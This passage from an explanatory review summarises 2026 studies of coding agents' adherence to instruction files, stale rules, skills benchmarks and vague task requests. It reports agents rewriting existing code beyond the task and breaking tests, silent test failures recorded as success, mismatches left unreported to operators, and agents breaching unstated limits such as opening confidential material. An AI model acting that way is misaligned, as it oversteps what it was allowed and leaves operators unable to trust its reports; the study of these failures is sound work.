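Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied agents outside experiments by comparing the instruction files of 268 public projects with 6,541 changes that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made there. They used a language model to pick out 14,902 possible instructions and kept the 6,552 that it judged clear, concrete and possible to check from the resulting files. This excludes instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for likely mistakes and poor style), because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

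Another model then wrote a small checking program for each instruction. The researchers accepted a program only if it gave the right answer on at least two made-up examples and an independently written program largely agreed with it. That left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real change.

Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every applicable change, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none. On average, they followed instructions about how to write the code 63.6% of the time and instructions about testing 49.2% of the time. That was the only difference between topics that held up when the researchers excluded instructions that applied to few changes. Agents followed instructions about the code's architecture and the development process less than 40% of the time on average, but there were few examples of these. Copilot followed instructions 66.0% of the time on average,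 compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex.

The split between instructions that agents always follow and those they never follow is probably less sharp than it looks. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and a quarter applied to just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Small samples don't fully explain the split, though, because 86% of the instructions that applied to at least five changes still fell at one extreme or the other.

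The checking programs are a bigger problem. Voria and colleagues read 94 of them and judged 67 correct. A common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as the only thing allowed. A program with that mistake will tend to reject change after change, so agents will seem never to follow the instruction.

Many checks are also all-or-nothing. For instance, a check on function names passes a change only if every new or modified name complies. An agent that marked most functions but missed a few, as in McMillan's longer sessions, would fail such a check nearly every time. Agents may therefore be recorded as never following some instructions that they follow most of the time within each change. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the instructions agents always follow may only describe what they would have done anyway.

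### When the file and the code disagree about a convention

Instruction files often stay the same while the project changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a count of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI agents had not changed since they were first saved. A stale instruction is a line that no longer matches the project's code, and an agent that reads one has to choose between the file and the code.

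In the experiments so far, agents nearly always followed the instruction file when it conflicted with existing code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports 39 trials in which a written standard contradicted working code in the same project. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it required the worse practice. For example, the code stored money in whole cents, but the standard called for division that leaves fractions and rounding errors, and the agents wrote the division.

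Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects on the same principle, each with a feature to add. In one, the instruction file calls for progress messages through `print`, while every existing module uses a logging library. They used 16 such conventions, each in both directions, so that a model's bias toward one option couldn't favour the file or the code overall. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice as it stood and twice with an extra sentence in the operator's personal instruction file, which the harness loads in every project, for a total of 320 runs.

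Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned it in two of 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, Codex rewrote the code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

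When a project's documentation and code disagree, the extra sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code. Claude Code had matched the code in only 7.5% of its choices before and now did so in 94.4%, while Codex went from 0.8% to 88.3%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and both reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Every run passed its tests, compared with 89.4% without the extra sentence.

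Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each kind of text reaches the model. The harness passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The extra sentence also arrives as an instruction, so the model can give it as much weight as the file. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that agents do what they are explicitly told. Xu and Wu didn't test the sentence in other places, which might have distinguished between the two explanations.

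In all 40 projects, the code was up to date and the instruction file was wrong. The reverse can also happen when a team decides to switch to logging and updates the file long before anyone converts the old modules. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would presumably keep writing `print`. The second half of the sentence, which asks for a list of inconsistencies, doesn't have this drawback, but nobody has tested it alone.

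### When a command or a folder has moved

An outdated convention leads an agent to write the wrong kind of code, whereas an outdated path or command doesn't work, so the agent has to find the right one itself. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real examples of outdated paths or commands, all of which had survived later edits to their files. In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the listed test command pointed to a folder that had moved in July 2026. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file gave the old location of a piece of code. In aghub, the steps for adding a component named a folder that had since moved to another part of the project.

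The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects and made 22 tasks out of them. Claude Code tried each task with the line left stale, with it corrected, and with it deleted. It ran each version five to seven times with each of two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Instruction | Stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
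| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether the agent used a stale line depended mostly on whether the task led to it. Every fix ended with a test run, so the agent used the old command in nearly every pyflow run. In aghub, the agent went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went to the old folder in four of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12. None of the cog tasks needed the code that had moved, and the agent never looked for it.

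The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whichever version of the line they had, so a pass rate would not show any harm from the stale test command. The folder it named no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had shortened the output by passing it through another program, such as `tail`, which keeps only the last few lines. Because that program succeeded, the system recorded a success, which made the error easy to miss. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

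The agents usually recovered, typically within two to four steps. The extra work was small and measurable only for Sonnet on the test command, where a run took 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Even that difference is tentative, because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But every later session that needs the line will repeat the extra work.

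None of the 732 runs edited an instruction file, and no final message recommended correcting the stale line. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 told the operator about the mismatch at the end. Leaving the file alone was reasonable, since the agent's job was to fix a bug and many operators wouldn't want unrequested edits. Failing to report the mismatch is harder to defend, because the operator then has no reason to suspect the file. Xu and Wu got both of their agents to report outdated conventions every time with a one-sentence request. The same request might work for outdated paths, though nobody has tried it.

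Deleting a stale line is easier than correcting it, but it worked less well. Without the aghub line, 20 runs guessed the old folder from the code's layout. Without the pyflow command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, and its runs took 7.8 tool calls, no fewer than with the stale line. Deletion helps somewhat more with conventions. In another comparison from *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, cited by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents chose the better practice every time when the written standard required it, a third of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard required the worse practice.

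### A rule that clashed with the task

An up-to-date rule can also hurt results on a particular task. Dhuri found this by accident in the experiment where a rules file lowered Codex's score on the hidden tests by about a third. The rule responsible concerns idempotency keys. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. When a customer's connection drops during a payment, their app may resend the request, and the customer could pay twice. To prevent this, the app attaches a unique code, the idempotency key, to the request, and the server ignores any repeat with the same code.

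Dhuri's file required such a key for "any handler that can be retried". Nearly any request can be sent twice, so the rule could apply to almost every handler. The file also told agents to take the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, which favoured applying the rule broadly, even though another instruction was to do only what the task asked.

One project's task was to let users create access keys, and Codex made the server reject any creation request without an idempotency key. The hidden tests send ordinary requests without that key, so only one of the three tests passed. The same thing happened to some degree in six of Codex's 12 projects. In the four worst cases, none of which handles payments, fewer than half of the tests passed. Each project's later steps built on the first, so one early decision could spoil all three.

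The other three agents put the task first, and their scores barely changed. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading is defensible from the file's text, but the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the task. If Dhuri had scored the agents on following that one rule, Codex would probably have come first.

High obedience therefore helps only if the rules are good, and a broad rule is risky with an agent that takes it literally. Narrowing the rule with an "if" may weaken it, as the results of Tsuchida and colleagues suggest. A direct sentence that names its subject, such as "Every payment request must carry an idempotency key", avoids both problems in theory, but nobody has tested it.

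### Common remedies and the evidence for them

When an agent ignores a rule, operators often put the rule in capital letters, but none of these experiments compares the same rule with and without capitals. McMillan's marker rule contained the word "MUST", and the agent marked about two thirds of the functions, but no plainer version was tested. Xu and Wu note that Claude Code introduces instruction files with a warning, partly in capitals, that they override the model's default behaviour. Codex has no such warning, and it followed the stale files slightly more often, 93.9% of the time against Claude Code's 86.4%. The two ran different models, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect much from capitals.

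Repeating the rule is more promising, because McMillan's agent tended to drop it as it wrote more code. McMillan suggests a hook that shows the agent the rule again during the session, but did not test one. Dhuri planned a condition that restated the rules at every step, but never ran it. A reminder might prevent the decline, but the cause is unknown, and some of the misses came within the first few functions, before a reminder would seem necessary.

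The advice to shorten files has been tested, and shorter files did not help. Sonnet 4.6 marked 60% of functions with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line one. The test scored only one rule, surrounded by ordinary project guidance, in files of up to 500 lines. It doesn't show what happens when a file contains 50 rules that all matter, or when it runs to thousands of lines. Shorter files have other advantages, since fewer lines can become outdated or conflict with a task.

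Automatic checks ought to work best, because they don't depend on whether the agent follows instructions. But none of these studies tested whether giving agents a check makes them follow a rule more often, so this is an inference from how checks work. Checks can also raise false alarms. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's study of 118 agent failures and the rules and checks that came after them, reports one that returned weeks later.

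Checks, like rules, can be wrong. About three in ten of the programs that Voria and colleagues inspected did not test what they were supposed to, even though they had passed two rounds of automatic screening. A small, older model wrote them, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, an operator who asks an agent to write a check should run it on code that breaks the rule, to confirm that it reports the violation.

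Mehtiyev and colleagues propose several checks for stale lines, none of which has been tested. A harness could warn about any path in an instruction file that doesn't exist. Missing paths are easy to detect, but someone still has to decide whether each one is a mistake. An agent or harness could also treat a test run that finds no tests as a failure, which would have caught the pyflow problem in its first session, even when `tail` hid the error.

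## Experiments on skills

Skills let an agent skip guidance that a task doesn't need, but the agent also has to decide which skills to load, and it can choose wrongly.

### How a skill reaches the model

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, has a short description at the top and instructions below. In the login project, a skill for changing the database might look like this:

```
name: database-change
description: Adds or alters database tables. Use when a task changes what the app stores.

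1. Write the change as a new file in `migrations`.
2. Run `npm run migrate` on a copy of the database.
3. Run the tests against the copy.
```

The model sees only a skill's first two lines until it asks for the skill or the operator types the skill's name as a command. According to *Cortex* (2026), what matters is whether the harness loads text automatically or the agent must choose to load it.

*One Skill Too Many* (2026) points out that an agent chooses between two similar skills based on a few hundred characters about each, and sees the detailed requirements only afterward. When an operator's personal skill and a project's skill have the same name, Claude Code uses the personal one, Gemini CLI uses the project's, and Codex lists both.

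A skill can fail because the agent doesn't open it, opens it but doesn't follow it, or follows it but the instructions are bad.

### How often agents open and follow the right skill

In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents opened a skill and whether they followed it. They built 177 tasks from 79 public skills. Each task called for one of the skills, and the agent saw that skill's name and description but had to work out that it applied. They tested eight models on the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex.

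The agents opened the right skill in 32% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and harness. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 opened it at least 94% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 opened it about a third of the time. In Codex, the last three models opened it in 65% to 71% of runs, about twice as often.

Even when the agent opened the skill, no setup met more than 64% of the skill's requirements on average. Han, Xu and colleagues tried to count only requirements that an agent wouldn't meet without the skill, but they didn't fully succeed. Their averages imply that DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code met about 37% of the requirements when it never opened the skill, compared with 59% when it did.

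A missed skill can also lower the pass rate. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks with expert-written skills and made the conditions gradually more realistic. The table shows the pass rates of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 over three attempts at each task under each condition.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The expert-written skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
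| The same skills, with the agent deciding which to load | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| Five skills the agent found by searching about 34,000, including the expert-written ones | 40.1% |
| Five skills found the same way, with the expert-written ones removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

When the agent could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the expert-written ones in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when other skills were mixed in. Loading more skills doesn't always help, though. Kimi K2.5, in a different harness, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, but it passed no more often when it was told to load them all.

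A skill's description may be accurate and still not match the task. *mimeo* (2026) built skills from the public work of well-known AI experts, and the agent opened them in five of 16 runs. It never opened the skill based on Richard Sutton, whose research agenda, the paper notes, doesn't necessarily look relevant to a code review.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this question, but it has no results yet. The published plan calls for 20,400 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses. The runs will vary how much a skill's name and description reveal, how many other skills are present (up to 139), and whether an instruction tells the agent to use skills. Most conditions will have ten runs for each task and setup, because an agent may open a skill on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

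The plan starts from tasks and skills so well matched that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 opens the right skill in 60 runs out of 60. The results should therefore show what makes agents miss a skill they would normally open, but not how often they miss skills in ordinary projects. Lee and colleagues also point out that a moderate rate is a problem for longer jobs. If a job needs four skills and the agent has an independent 60% chance of opening each one, it will open all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). An operator who needs a skill opened every time can type its name rather than rely on the agent to choose it.

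### What expert-written skills add on SkillsBench

Liu and colleagues took their tasks from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of whether skills help. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including software, natural science, finance and office work. Each task comes with skills from experts and an automatic check of the result. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of harness and model on every task, three times with the skills available and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total.

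Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 setups improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Li and colleagues also report normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of its runs without skills and 66.5% with them. It gained 19.7 points out of a possible 53.2:

normalized gain = (66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%

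Normalized gain, the share of the remaining possible improvement that an agent achieves, makes it easier to compare agents that start from different levels. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points and MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8, but their normalized gains were 32.6% and 20.5%, because GPT-5.5 had far less room to improve. The average normalized gain across all setups was 25.5%. The measure can mislead near the top of the scale, where a rise from 96% to 98% counts as a normalized gain of 50%.

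The benefit varied a lot by field:

| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills add less where models already know a lot from training, as they do with programming. Even the 11.6-point gain for software depends heavily on one task, replaying a language model's cache. Its pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4% with a skill that included a ready-to-run script. The other 15 tasks gained about 6 points on average.

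Skills didn't consistently raise costs, whereas instruction files raised them by about a fifth in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues. Li and colleagues could calculate a price for ten setups, and with skills the average run became cheaper in six and more expensive in four. The average cost rose from $5.21 to $6.74 a run for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and fell from $22.70 to $14.02 for OpenHands with Opus 4.8.

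### Small skills and large ones

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted tasks by the total length of their skills' main files. The last column is the normalized gain, calculated from the average pass rates.

| Length of the skills | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
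|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 | 30% |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 | 27% |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 | 24% |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 | 1% |

This is weaker evidence for short skills than it looks, because nobody shortened a skill and reran the same task. The groups contain different tasks, and a task that needs a long skill may be harder to help with. The group with the longest skills has only five tasks. Still, the pattern fits what Li and colleagues saw in the runs behind the ten largest gains, where the skills supplied specifics such as the right data source or an exact file format.

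### How the choice of tasks affects the average

The 16.6-point average comes from tasks that Li and colleagues selected partly because skills affected the results. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and the guidelines called for tasks that were much easier with skills. Reviewers ran the candidates with and without skills and rejected those with "no measurable separation between conditions". This selection raises the average gain, but it makes sense for a benchmark that compares agents' use of skills, since tasks that skills can't affect wouldn't help with the comparison.

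The published figures don't show how much the reviewers' filter raised the average gain, because many submissions were rejected for other reasons, such as artificial data or a faulty check. If the reviewers had rejected one task on which skills made no difference for every task they kept, the average gain across kept and rejected tasks would be 8.3 points. Even after filtering, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills.

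The skills in the benchmark were also unusually good. Li and colleagues gave them an average of 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills, and call this "an optimistic scenario".

Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that the skills nearly spell out the solutions. In one task, the agent has to find which days had flooding at a set of monitoring stations. Its three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting flooding days. Li and colleagues checked for leaks by rejecting skills that contained a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. But a skill can pass that check and still fit a task far more closely than anything an operator is likely to find in a public collection.

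### Public skills on software tasks

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the skills instead of the tasks. They picked 98 public software skills from a marketplace's rankings and paired each with a real project. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements (small programming jobs the skill should help with) and tests to check them. Codex and Claude Code each ran all 980 requirements with two models, once with the skill and once without. The score is the average share of tests passed, as in Dhuri's experiment.

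Skills raised the average score from 76.6% to 76.9%. Han, Zhang and colleagues classified a skill as helpful or harmful if its effect across the ten requirements was statistically significant:

| Result | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4 | 4.1% |
| Harmful | 2 | 2.0% |
| No detectable effect | 92 | 93.9% |

Six of the 98 skills had significant effects at p < 0.05, but about five would pass that threshold even if no skill had any effect. Two of the six results are more convincing than the rest because the effects were large and went in the same direction in all four setups. The `viper-configuration` skill raised the score by 17.7 points, and `asyncio-patterns` lowered it by 17.0.

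A skill with no detectable effect may still help a little, since ten requirements with one run per condition would miss a modest benefit. But across all 3,920 pairs of runs, the average gain was only 0.3 points, and 69% of pairs had identical scores with and without the skill.

Several differences between the two benchmarks could explain why skills helped so much less here than on SkillsBench, but the choice of models probably isn't one of them. GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.5 points on SkillsBench but 0.8 here. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, but here it lost 0.3 in Codex and gained 0.6 in Claude Code. The agents can't have missed the skills either, because the researchers loaded them by command at the start of every run.

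The tasks and skills are a better explanation. Han, Zhang and colleagues kept requirements for which the skill made no difference. All their tasks are in software, where SkillsBench also found one of its smallest gains. Many of the skills cover popular tools such as Django and pandas, which models probably already know well. The requirements were also detailed, because the model that wrote them had to include all the information a reader would need in each one.

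The model wrote each requirement from the skill's own text, so the skill matched the job better than it usually would in practice, which should have favoured the skills. The tests are less certain because a model also wrote them and the researchers have not yet checked them by hand.

Han, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the harness and model, partly because 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when Kimi K2.6 moved from one harness to the other. But if most skills have no effect, chance would put their measured effects slightly above or below zero, and a large share would switch anyway. For most skills, the data can't distinguish a real difference between harnesses from chance.

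### Skills that agents write for themselves

Writing a good skill takes expertise and time, which an agent could save people by writing the skill itself. Li and colleagues tested this approach. For each task, one agent read the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

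| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. This loss is much clearer than the one from machine-written instruction files, which made no statistically significant difference to the pass rate. The tasks may partly explain it, because Li and colleagues chose ones that need specialist knowledge, and a model without that knowledge will struggle to write a guide.

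They read a small number of runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the second agent never looked at the skills. That can't explain why those agents did worse with skills than without them, because an unopened skill should leave the result about the same. In Claude Code, both stages took place in one run, and on one task the agent was still writing the skill when the run ended.

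Some skills also contained errors. One task asks for the mass of a scanned object, and the first agent's skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that the scan was in millimetres. This was a guess, but the second agent followed it without question, and its answer was off by a factor of 1,000. The task may have been unclear and the guess reasonable, since Li and colleagues changed the check ten days later to accept the millimetre reading as well.

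Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, got a better result on 75 of the same tasks. Their agent, MUSE, attempts the task. If the attempt yields a usable solution, MUSE turns it into a skill, tests the skill and revises it if a check fails. The researchers then ran the task five more times with the skill. They compared MUSE with Codex and Claude Code, which wrote skills from their own attempts. All the agents used GPT-5.5.

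| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |

MUSE wrote usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On the 47, it scored 85.2% with its own skills, 81.2% with the human-written ones and 74.9% with none. The averages imply that on the other 28, it scored zero without skills and about 24% with the human-written ones. So MUSE's own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, but only the human-written ones helped with tasks it couldn't do at all.

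The two studies differ mainly in when the agent wrote the skill. In SkillsBench, it had to write the skill before trying the task, so it could only record what it expected to work. In MUSE, it wrote the skill after an attempt and could record what had worked. The timing probably matters more than testing and revision, since Codex and Claude Code also gained a little in Lin and colleagues' experiment without MUSE's cycle of checks. MUSE's testing was also limited. Only 8% of its skills came with tests, and for the rest it relied on trial runs and feedback from the original attempt.

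The MUSE result has a large weakness, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each skill on the same task it came from, so it could carry over details of that solution. They found no hard-coded answers in the skills, but some included file names, folders or number ranges from the original run. Similarly, the self-written skill with the best result in SkillsBench named the exact parts of the app to fix.

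*MUSE-Autoskill* also includes a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, which has several versions of each task. MUSE passed 43 of its 100 cases without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with human-written ones. With one run per case, the five-case gain from MUSE's own skills could easily be luck. Those skills did help another agent, Hermes, which scored 37.2% without skills, 51.9% with MUSE's skills and 48.0% with human-written ones, but this was again on the tasks the skills came from.

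It seems safest for an operator to keep an agent's skill only after the agent has done the job successfully, and even then to test the skill on a different job of the same kind. For example, one of MUSE's own skills, for controlling a simulated heating system, recorded a way of tuning the controller that had worked once, and the success rate on that task fell from 80% to 20%.

Adapting existing skills may be another option. Liu and colleagues had Opus 4.6 search their large collection of skills and rewrite the ones it found to fit each task. This raised the pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that wasn't built around skills.

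### One skill that helped and one that harmed

The `viper-configuration` skill explains how to use Viper, a Go library that reads a program's settings. Its ten requirements involve settings that can come from several sources, such as a file or the operating system, with rules about which source takes precedence. The skill led the agent to use Viper in all 40 runs. Without the skill, the agent used Viper in only 20 of 40 runs, although it already knew the library. It often wrote its own settings reader instead, which passed the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's. On one requirement, the skill raised the score from 26.7% to 93.3%.

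The `github-actions-templates` skill contains templates for workflow files, which tell GitHub to run jobs such as tests automatically. One requirement was to add four workflow files to a folder called `ci`. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put them in that folder and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, the agent copied a template whose first line gave a location in `.github/workflows`, the folder where GitHub looks for a project's own workflows. It put the files in `.github/workflows/ci`, and 14 of the 16 checks failed. The same mistake caused failures on two more of the skill's ten requirements.

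Both skills covered the right subject, and the agent followed both. The Viper skill supplied a method that the request hadn't specified, but the template replaced a detail that the request had already given. Han, Zhang and colleagues advise skill authors to avoid fixed paths and values for this reason. A line such as "Save the file where the task says" might also have prevented the mistake, although nobody has tested it.

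Whether a skill helps also depends on what the agent would do without it. The `github-actions-templates` skill changed the score by about two points or less in the other three setups. A skill for Vitest, a program that tests JavaScript code, raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 mini by 41.3 points, mostly because it led the agent to install the project's missing tools and run the tests. The other setups did so in nine or ten of their ten runs without the skill, and it gave them no consistent benefit.

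## Experiments on how the task is described

Instruction files and skills supplement the operator's request, but the request itself can matter more. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, rewriting task descriptions in more detail helped GPT-5.2 far more than any instruction file did. Other researchers removed information from clear descriptions and found that agents usually guess what is missing and continue.

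### Three kinds of gap

Suppose the manager of a community hall, who doesn't program, has an agent look after the hall's booking website and writes to it, "The booking calendar is messed up, please fix it."

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts the gaps in requests into three types, and the request about the "messed up" calendar has all three. The goal is missing, because the user never says what the calendar should show. Premises, the conditions the result must meet, are also missing, such as leaving saved bookings alone. The terminology is ambiguous, because "messed up" could mean wrong dates, an ugly layout or double bookings. An agent that finds an ugly layout may tidy it and report success, even if the user meant something else.

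Li, Wu and Chang had a language model rewrite small programming puzzles so that each contained one type of gap, such as not mentioning that a list has to be in descending order. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 89.0% of the clear puzzles and 8.9% of the vague ones. It solved 6.7% of puzzles with ambiguous terms, 9.8% with missing goals and 10.4% with missing premises. Those rates correspond to 11, 16 and 17 puzzles out of 164, so the order could easily be due to chance. The overall drop was so large partly because the reviewers kept only vague puzzles that nobody could solve without making assumptions.

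### Missing goals, context and limits

Newer agents also do badly with incomplete requests. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions, repairing a broken Python installation and producing a sales report. Each task has a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context (the files, sources and tools to use) or the limits on what the agent may do are ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

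The researchers scored every version against the complete description, checking whether the agent finished the job and stayed within the limits, including limits left out of its request. If an agent asked a question, nobody answered. With the complete description, agents finished the job in 77.0% of runs, nearly always within the limits. The table shows the results for the other six versions.

| What the request left unclear | Finished the job | Stayed within the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
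|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Limits, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents finished least often when the goal was missing. Unclear context also raised token use from about 107,000 to about 174,000 per run, probably because agents had to search for and compare possible sources. When the limits were missing, agents finished as many jobs as with the complete description but broke a limit in every job they finished, which makes this gap the hardest for an operator to notice.

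The zero in the last row comes from versions in which the researchers also made the off-limits tools sound harmless. In a meeting-scheduling task, they told the agent to use any material that "appears useful", so an agent that opened confidential material had little reason to think it shouldn't. The result shows that agents can't be relied on to infer an unstated limit, which is different from ignoring a stated one. Some of the requests without a goal are also unrealistically bare. One names a file but doesn't ask for anything.

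Agents asked questions in at most a third of runs, and least often when the limits were unclear. An agent can start work without limits more easily than without a goal. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to these questions would have raised the share of finished jobs by about 15 points when the goal was unclear. This averages 6.6 points for ambiguous goals and 24.2 for missing ones. They took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. With a missing goal, 31.8% of runs included a question, and those runs would have finished about 76 points more often:

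estimated gain = 0.318 × 76 points ≈ 24 points

So the 15 points are the gain from fully answering the questions that agents asked. Stating the goal in the request helps every run, including those in which the agent would have guessed instead of asking. Agents' completion rate with the complete description was 51 points higher than with an ambiguous goal and 63 points higher than with no goal.

### Which details help with a bug

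Most of those tasks aren't bug fixes, and different details may be useful for fixing bugs. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied 112 real software issues that experts had marked as too vague and sorted the missing information into six categories. They had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified descriptions to leave out information from one or more of these categories. An agent using Seed OSS 36B, a mid-sized open model, passed 23.7% of 700 such rewrites, compared with 43.8% with the original descriptions.

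To find out which categories mattered most, they trained a statistical model to predict whether a run would pass based on the information present. They then calculated how much each category shifted the prediction, averaged over combinations of the other categories (its Shapley value). The table shows each category's share of the total.

| Information | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | An error message or the wrong output | 34% |
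| How to make the fix | Which function to change | 18% |
| Version and environment | Which version of Python | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 11% |
| Outside references | Another library's documentation | 7% |

The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Expected behaviour ranks surprisingly low, given how much a missing goal hurt results in AM-BENCH. This is probably because a clear description of an error often implies the goal of fixing it, which wouldn't be true of a request for a new feature.

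The same researchers looked at which questions users can answer, counting a question as answerable if it asked for something that only the original issue contained. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a user can see or do, such as "Which Python version?" or a request to share the error output. Unanswerable ones asked how the program works internally, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this test. People who report bugs in these projects are often programmers, so the hall manager could probably answer even fewer, but could easily send a screenshot.

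Asking fewer questions could work as well as asking more. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue, and the agent then passed 35.6% of the tasks. A small model that the researchers had trained to ask answerable questions about important details asked 3.0, and the agent passed 36.8%. The agent passed 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the original issue. Leaving answerability out of the training lowered the pass rate to 24.4%, so questions that users can't answer barely helped.

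### What agents work out for themselves

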